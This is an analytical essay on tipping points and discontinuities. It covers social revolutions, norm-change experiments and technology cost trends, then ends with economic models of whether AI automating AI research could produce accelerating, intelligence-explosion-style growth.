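*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used thresholds to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position to be very secure. The Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. At the start of 1917, weeks before the Russian monarchy fell, Lenin said in Switzerland that he did not expect a revolution in Russia in his lifetime.

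Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike a government often pretend to support it. When choosing which side to support in public, each person weighs the rewards and punishments against the discomfort of lying. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it becomes less risky. Those who most dislike the government switch first, and their example persuades people who dislike it less to follow.

The table shows three of Kuran's imaginary societies. Expected support is the share of people who everyone believes are siding with the opposition, with influential people counted more heavily.

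| Society | Open opposition now | Expected support needed to set off a revolution | Open opposition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people privately want change | 0% | No amount is enough | No revolution |
| More people privately want change | 0% | Over 50% | 80% |
| As above, and siding with the opposition brings more rewards | 0% | Over 20% | 100% |

All three societies look equally calm because nobody in them openly opposes the government. A demonstration that convinced people that a quarter of the population opposed the government would bring it down in the third society but change nothing in the other two. After a revolution, people speak freely about grievances they had hidden, which gives historians plenty of evidence that it was bound to come.

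In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this theory to the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. By hiding their dislike of these governments, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Anonymous polls could in principle have revealed what people thought. The Czechoslovak government did collect opinion data, but every issue of its bulletin carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

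Evidence from East Germany casts doubt on one of Kuran's assumptions, that people know their own influence on the outcome is negligible and ignore it. Lohmann describes a survey of 1,300 residents of Leipzig, where large protests took place in autumn 1989. Many respondents said their actions had been politically influential. Opp, one of the researchers behind the survey, concluded that protesters had overestimated their chance of success. Lohmann objected that the data could not show whether they had overestimated their influence. The survey took place in late 1990, after the protesters had won, which may have affected their memories. If the answers are roughly right, some people joined because they hoped to change the outcome, not only because joining had become safer. That is compatible with Kuran's main claim, that people had hidden their views.

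Scholars may also have been surprised for other reasons. Walters and Howard (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, compared research from around 1989 with research from around the 2011 Arab uprisings. They argue that nobody could expect political scientists to predict such events, but that trends within the discipline had left scholars badly prepared even to explain them.

### Experiments with a committed minority

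History can't show what would have happened if a movement had been slightly smaller, but an experiment can test this. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw the same picture of a face and each gave it a name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on one name.

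The researchers then added confederates, who always used a different name, even when it failed to match. Confederates made up less than 25% of the members in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end, compared with 72% to 100% in the groups with larger ones. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

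A simple model explains why a minority much smaller than half the group can get nearly everyone to adopt a new name for something. Suppose people remember the names used in their last 12 meetings and use whichever came up more often. If 25% of the group is committed to the new name, an uncommitted member will at first encounter it in about 3 of 12 meetings. But by chance, about one in 70 will encounter it at least 7 times and switch. That member's partners then encounter the new name more often, so some of them switch too. If people choose at random when the two names tie, this process continues until nearly everyone has switched. With 20% committed, it stalls after fewer than 2% of the others have switched.

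In Centola and colleagues' full simulations, the threshold for large populations was 24.3%. This is very close to the experimental result, but they had set the simulations' memory length from participants' behaviour in the same experiment, so the agreement is partly due to fitting.

The experiment is good evidence that a small change in the size of a minority can determine whether a convention survives. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is 25%, because there were only ten groups and participants had no reason to care which name their group adopted. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. People's attachment to an established custom or belief could raise the threshold, although in their model a moderate bias towards the old convention raised it only slightly.

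### Why estimates of the threshold differ

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual threshold for social conventions at 20% to 30%, but notes that it depends on how people are connected. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% for earlier studies. These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The lowest is a share of a whole country's population and comes from research on civil resistance, while the highest comes from research on women in politics.

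The threshold also depends on how a model represents people. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), converting people with longer memories generally takes a larger committed minority. A minority above the threshold can still fail to win in the time available, because small minorities take longer to win than large ones. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues modelled people meeting in groups instead of pairs in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021). They found that a very small minority could be enough if people were reluctant to change their views, and that group size had a complicated effect.

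Researchers may be able to predict a society's threshold if they know enough about its members' incentives. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes laboratory societies in which people's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. Anyone who abandoned the norm early faced a penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of these societies. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and kept norms that had become harmful to them. A group can therefore stay below its threshold long after most members would benefit from change.

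Other experiments show that groups can easily fail to tip. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran an experiment around the 2020 American elections. Participants earned money by coordinating their choices, and after they had settled on a norm, the researchers changed the incentives to favour a new one. Their working paper, *Group Identities Make Fragile Tipping Points*, reports that groups switched quickly when the options had neutral labels. Labelling the options with partisan political images impeded the switch, even though the images had no effect on what anyone earned.

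Outside the laboratory, people who try to start a tipping process can't control such associations. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021) studied environmental norms and found that the same intervention can tip a group, do little or provoke a backlash. Tipping was more likely when the new behaviour was cheap and many people disliked being better off than others, and less likely when the behaviour was expensive and most people cared only about themselves. They conclude that no method of starting a tipping process is foolproof.

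### An S-curve without a critical share

The spread of a product can look like tipping even if no critical share exists. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), by Frank Bass, assumes that people buy a product for the first time either on their own initiative or in imitation of earlier buyers. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already have the product, its growth rate is

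dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the strength of independent buying, q is the strength of imitation, and 1 − F is the share still to buy. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for p and between 0.38 and 0.53 for q. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the product spreads like this:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
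| Share who have bought it | 0% | 3% | 9% | 21% | 38% | 59% | 77% | 88% | 95% |

Sales peak in year 9, when about half of the eventual buyers have the product. Adoption rises slowly at first and then quickly, but there is no particular share of buyers that triggers the faster growth. Growth is positive from the first day because a few people always buy without waiting for others.

The models predict different outcomes after a setback. Suppose half of the buyers gave the product up in year 6, cutting the share from 21% to about 10%. In the Bass model, the share would return to 21% in less than two years. In a group with a critical mass of 15%, adoption would collapse, because the remaining buyers would start to leave too.

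Bass tested the model on past sales of 11 kinds of household goods, and it predicted the timing and height of the sales peaks well. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the pattern has recurred for many products in many countries. An S-shaped adoption curve is therefore poor evidence that a product has passed a tipping point. Products that reached a substantial share of their market and then collapsed would be much better evidence that a critical share exists.

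### Thresholds identified afterwards

Granovetter recognised that it is hard to measure people's thresholds before they act. A researcher can look at the order in which villagers adopted a new practice and give the tenth adopter a threshold of nine, but this only restates what happened, and Granovetter called the procedure "tautological".

Granovetter describes a 1977 study in which David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to find which characteristics went with low or high thresholds, then predicted the outcomes in the other five. When these characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods. When they explained a little more than half, the predictions became far better than the alternatives. However, some of the characteristics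 could not have been measured in advance, so this was not a true forecast.

Relatedly, researchers rarely count failed movements. Suppose 100 movements each win over 10% of a population, and five of them go on to transform their countries. Someone who studies only those five will find that change sped up after 10% every time, even though the other 95 failed. Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody had anticipated, comparing this to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but it can't show how often hidden discontent leads to revolution. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because researchers record every group, including those that don't change.

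People also use "tipping point" for almost any fast change, including changes where nobody influenced anyone else. Granovetter quotes the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* mentions a more recent case, the sudden end of handshaking when COVID-19 broke out. Some people probably stopped because others had, but many were reacting to the same danger. To show that such a change was a tipping point, a researcher would need evidence that people were responding to one another and that the old custom would have survived if fewer people had abandoned it early on.

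## The record of past technologies

Histories of technology favour dramatic inventions. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts tried to find out how often technologies actually advance by jumps. The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, with measures ranging from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts measured a jump in a technology's progress, or discontinuity, by how many years it put the technology ahead of its earlier trend. Suppose a performance measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine raises it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If past growth was exponential, the researchers extrapolated the percentage growth instead. They called a jump "robust" if it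 clearly broke with an established trend. Many other jumps appeared only in data too sparse or noisy to show the earlier trend.

Ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
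| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
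| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The atomic bomb shows how to convert a jump in performance into years of earlier progress when the trend is exponential. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the best explosives improved from about half to twice the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, a fourfold gain. The first atomic weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further 2,250-fold gain. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 1,000 × ln(2,250)/ln(4), or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years from more detailed data.

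The atomic bomb did not initially make explosive power cheaper. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The comparison is rough and favours TNT, because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. The telegraph's advance was also limited, to short messages. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

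The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers expected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing hyperbolically, and if other ships were on the same path, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some of these jumps came from steady progress crossing a performance threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't set a transatlantic record because it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, and by the time one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Someone could have predicted this jump by tracking the range of aeroplanes, but not from Atlantic crossings alone.

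### How common are jumps?

Robust jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts started with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then looked for data on them. It therefore treats 32% as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general.

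Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had made a big jump. If a third of those would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter method, that leaves 4 in 50, which Sempere rounds to 10%.

Earlier work by AI Impacts allows a small check on that assumption. It had studied seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere thought had probably made big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. If the same fraction holds for all 12, about 5 of the 50 technologies made such jumps. A base rate of around 10% over a technology's lifetime is therefore reasonable, though it rests on one person's quick judgements and an overlap of only seven technologies.

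The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps as large as ten years of progress at the previous rate. However, the image-recognition trend covered only two years before AlexNet, the program that was supposed to have caused the jump.

Changes in the speed of progress may matter more than the jumps themselves. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. One explanation, in AI Impacts' *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, is that the first version of a device is usually so poor that many easy improvements remain. Computer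 hardware is the main counterexample, because its progress stayed smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

### Steady costs and sudden switching

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. This became known as Moore's law. Many other technologies have also improved exponentially, but more slowly. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving. The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, and the cost of solar panels by about 10%. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Coal, by contrast, cost about the same as it had in 1890, after inflation.

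Farmer and Lafond tested whether such trends can be extrapolated. They repeatedly took six years of past costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared more than 6,000 forecasts with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless, and forecasts further ahead had larger errors, about as the model predicted. For solar panels, the model's central forecast is that the price will fall 63% in ten years, with roughly a two-thirds chance that the actual price will be within a factor of two of the forecast price.

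A steady fall in cost can still cause a sudden change in use. Suppose a new product costs three times as much as an old one whose price never changes. If the new product gets cheaper at the rate of solar panels, about 10% a year, the two prices meet after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. If about two-thirds of buyers would switch at some point while the price ratio falls from 1.2 to 0.8, they would all switch within about four years.

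| Year | 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of new product ÷ price of old | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Buyers better off with the new one | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

In this example, hardly anyone buys the new product for the first seven years, but nearly everyone does eight years after that. Buyers don't influence one another, so there is no social tipping point. The date is hard to predict even when the trend holds, because misjudging the price by a factor of two shifts the predicted date by about seven years.

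Electricity is going through such a crossover now. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that more than 90% of new large renewable projects in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Solar plants with enough batteries to supply power around the clock are just reaching that point. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) puts the cost of their power at $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in very sunny regions, down from over $100 in 2020. By comparison, new coal power in China costs $70 to $85.

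Use of solar power grew less abruptly than the table suggests. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) found that energy from solar panels had grown by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. People bought panels for satellites and remote sites, or with subsidies, long before the panels could compete on price.

Experts have misjudged energy costs in both directions. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual rate was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23% fall, while the actual rate implies an 80% fall. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for decades.

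These smooth curves, too, come from a selected group of technologies. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. A new technology may therefore improve steadily, improve in a jump, or hardly get cheaper at all.

### The electric motor

A lower price is enough for a new product to spread when it simply replaces the old one, as solar power can replace coal power on the same grid. Electric motors took longer to raise productivity because factories had to change around them. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity.

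A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shafts, and factories often had several storeys to keep the shafts short. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change the work much.

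The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it, and engineers had to learn to design the new ones. Electricity also had to become cheaper. Electric motors did not supply more than half of factory power until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster. David attributed about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors, although this was a statistical association and could include the effects of other changes made at the same time.

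The productivity surge therefore came about 40 years after the first power stations, without a comparable improvement in the electric motor. This is the best historical evidence for the view that AI's economic effects will lag behind its capability. AI's lag could be shorter, because much of the delay with electricity came from waiting for buildings to wear out, and a firm can replace software faster than a factory.

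### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning work also distorts the statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology needs a lot of investment that national accounts mostly miss, such as training, new procedures and reorganisation.

In a hypothetical factory, 100 workers make 100 units a day. The manager moves ten of them to redesigning the production line, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity has fallen by 10%, although those ten workers are creating something valuable. When they finish, all 100 return to production and make 115 units a day. Productivity now appears to rise by 28%, from 90 to 115, but the factory makes only 15% more than it did at the start. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

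Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the official figure for American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if it had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment partly from companies' stock-market values, so an overvalued market would inflate the estimate.

The J-curve can explain why productivity disappoints at first and later seems to accelerate, even if the technology improves at a steady rate. But a useless technology produces the same early dip. Evidence that firms are reorganising their work would help to distinguish a useful technology from a useless one. Evidence of spending alone would not, because firms also spend money on technologies that fail.

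### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, argues that nothing grows exponentially for long and that an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) applied this idea to 13 lists of major milestones in the development of the universe, life and human society. Both exponential and S-shaped curves could fit the shrinking gaps between milestones. Modis preferred the S-curve and concluded that the pace of change had already peaked.

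The general point is sound, because every physical process runs into some limit, but the turning point is hard to identify before it arrives. For example, two S-curves might start at 1 and at first nearly double every year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After four years they would stand at 14 and 16, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. The first curve's absolute growth would begin to slow between years 6 and 7, and the second's in year 10.

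People often underestimate how far a technology can improve. Way and colleagues found that many energy models assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and that actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Solar's progress may be slowing now. Its average cost did not fall in 2025, but *Renewable power generation costs 2025* attributes this to more expensive finance offsetting cheaper equipment. One year without a decline can't show whether the technology is near its limit.

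The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new technology to take over as the old one levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as a "cascade of S-curves" that adds up to exponential growth. Computer hardware fits that description well, and so does AI's move from larger training runs to reasoning models. But Modis's S-curve and Kurzweil's cascade predict the same growth until the current method stops producing gains, so the past trend alone isn't enough to choose between them.

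### Technologies that help to improve themselves

People did nearly all the research behind these trends, and Sempere notes that the estimated base rate might apply only while that remains true. Still, some of the technologies contributed to their own progress, as solar panels did through sales. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so cheaper panels lead to more sales, more experience and still cheaper panels. If production grows exponentially, the law implies that cost falls exponentially. This loop sustained the improvement for decades without causing runaway acceleration.

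Computers are a closer precedent, since engineers use them to design better chips. Even with this help, Moore's law stayed close to exponential for decades. Farmer and Lafond mention studies that found superexponential improvement in computing over longer periods, which suggests Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. Those studies don't establish that using computers to design better computers caused the acceleration.

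The atomic bomb is a popular analogy for self-improving AI. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the analogy concerns the chain reaction, a feedback threshold at which a pile of uranium goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more material is added. The bomb's 7,000-year jump in explosive power happened mainly because atomic nuclei hold much more energy than chemical bonds. The jump is therefore evidence that a new physical principle can produce a leap, but not that research can become a chain reaction.

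Extrapolating an accelerating trend has failed before. The hyperbolic curve for warship size implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, but by many measures it took about 40 years before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. These failures are a good reason to doubt that growth will become infinite, but it can still speed up a great deal before it reaches a limit.

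The low base rate of jumps is also less reassuring for AI than it looks, because AI Impacts measures jumps against the previous rate of progress. METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, so a ten-year jump would have to multiply it about 200,000-fold. A model that could do tasks that take people an hour would have to be followed immediately by one that could do tasks that take about 100 working years. AI could therefore transform research without ever producing a jump large enough to appear in a study like AI Impacts'.

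## Models of AI speeding up AI research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design one better than itself, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form this loop together, provided that the improvements from one round help to produce the next. The loop doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

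Most technologies have some feedback of this kind. METR (2026) notes that some people call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential. The important disagreement is over how strong the feedback will be and how suddenly it will take effect.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built on Good's argument in a series of essays in 2008. He expected that an AI able to improve itself could go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, with little warning. One of his arguments, drawn from evolution, was that a modest improvement in a mind's design can make an enormous practical difference. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzees' and have much the same design, but only humans have travelled to the Moon.

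Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that someone will build an AI that is good at AI research before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and that the earlier AI will already have sped up progress. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily have failed to produce a simple improvement in that ability. AI companies look for useful improvements all the time and would find most of them early.

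Christiano still expected very fast change. He predicted in the essay that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It has never doubled in four years, so this would be an unmistakable warning. The two agreed that AI would probably transform the world, but disagreed about whether weaker systems would visibly start to do so first.

### The feedback condition

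Good's "unquestionably" ignores the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain economic growth includes both effects. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computation, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = kE^a / S^b

The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent a describes how much faster progress becomes when more research goes on at once. If a is 1, twice the effort produces progress twice as fast. If a is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If b is 1, doubling the level of the software halves the growth rate from the same effort.

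With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive b, growth slows down. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to S^(a−b), which rises with S only if a is greater than b. The feedback condition is therefore

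r = a/b > 1

Each time S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long. With b = 1, this factor is 0.87 if r is 1.2, and 1.23 if r is 0.7. The table shows how these small differences build up if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |
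| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take less than four years. Real software would reach some limit first.

r alone determines whether growth accelerates, but r and b together determine how sharply. If r is still 1.2 but b is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times.

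### Estimates of r

Software has improved at a fairly steady rate while companies have kept adding researchers and chips. Growth stays steady only if E^a and S^b grow at the same rate, which makes r equal to the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan within constraints such as a budget. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess.

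| Software | Period | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 2013–2024 | Test runs per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
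| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The four estimates based on counts of paper authors each rely on a single figure for the average pace of improvement and on assumptions about which values of a and b are plausible. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort.

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the strength of the program Stockfish, and it shows how badly the simple ratio can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4 and implies an explosion. Because the two quantities had not grown at steady rates, Erdil and colleagues instead fitted the formula to the whole history. They estimated an r of 0.83, which implies that progress would slow gradually, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the last.

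#### A test on current AI

AI now does some of the research at AI companies, so the relevant question is whether its present contribution is already large enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper behind METR's note, address this by multiplying three quantities:

- r, the return to research
- how much research effort increases when models become more capable
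- how much more capable models become when software improves

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The paper sets r at about 1 because software efficiency, staff and experiment compute had all been roughly tripling every year. It estimates that a 2.7-fold improvement in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

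The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Research also needs inputs other than engineering, so total research effort rises by less than the engineers' output.

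This seems to leave a comfortable margin below 15%, but the threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The table shows the threshold for four published estimates of that rate, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Annual improvement in software efficiency | r | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
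| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold by then, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the increase would have averaged about 19% a point over that stretch. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most uncertain part of the calibration is the effect of better models on the pace of research. The next evidence from inside the companies might help measure that effect.

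### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments use a lot of computation. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the supply of chips stays the same, researchers may have to wait for one another's experiments to finish. How serious this is depends on whether they can make do with less computation, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing more carefully which to run.

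Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard economic formula:

E = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is the labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight given to compute. The key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added.

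The next table compares the two cases, assuming that γ is 0.2, a is 1.5, b is 1, compute is fixed, and labour rises in proportion to software. Research effort and the growth rate both start at 1.

| Software level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort, σ = 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 43.6 |
| Growth rate, σ = 2 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 2.46 | 4.49 |
| Research effort, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
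| Growth rate, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

When labour can replace experiments, growth keeps accelerating. When it can't, growth speeds up by 8% and then slows, because research effort cannot exceed 5 while ideas keep getting harder to find. With σ below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

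The ceiling stops the acceleration but not necessarily progress, because companies can buy more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort grew at the same rate and r were 1, software would also improve 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the usual estimates of its recent pace. Better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips. This second feedback loop is slower than the software one because it requires building factories, data centres and power supply.

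#### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computation per researcher, they can presumably replace one with the other.

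Their first model counts raw computation and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computation got cheaper. The second model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, so whether the data support an explosion or a hard ceiling depends on which model is used.

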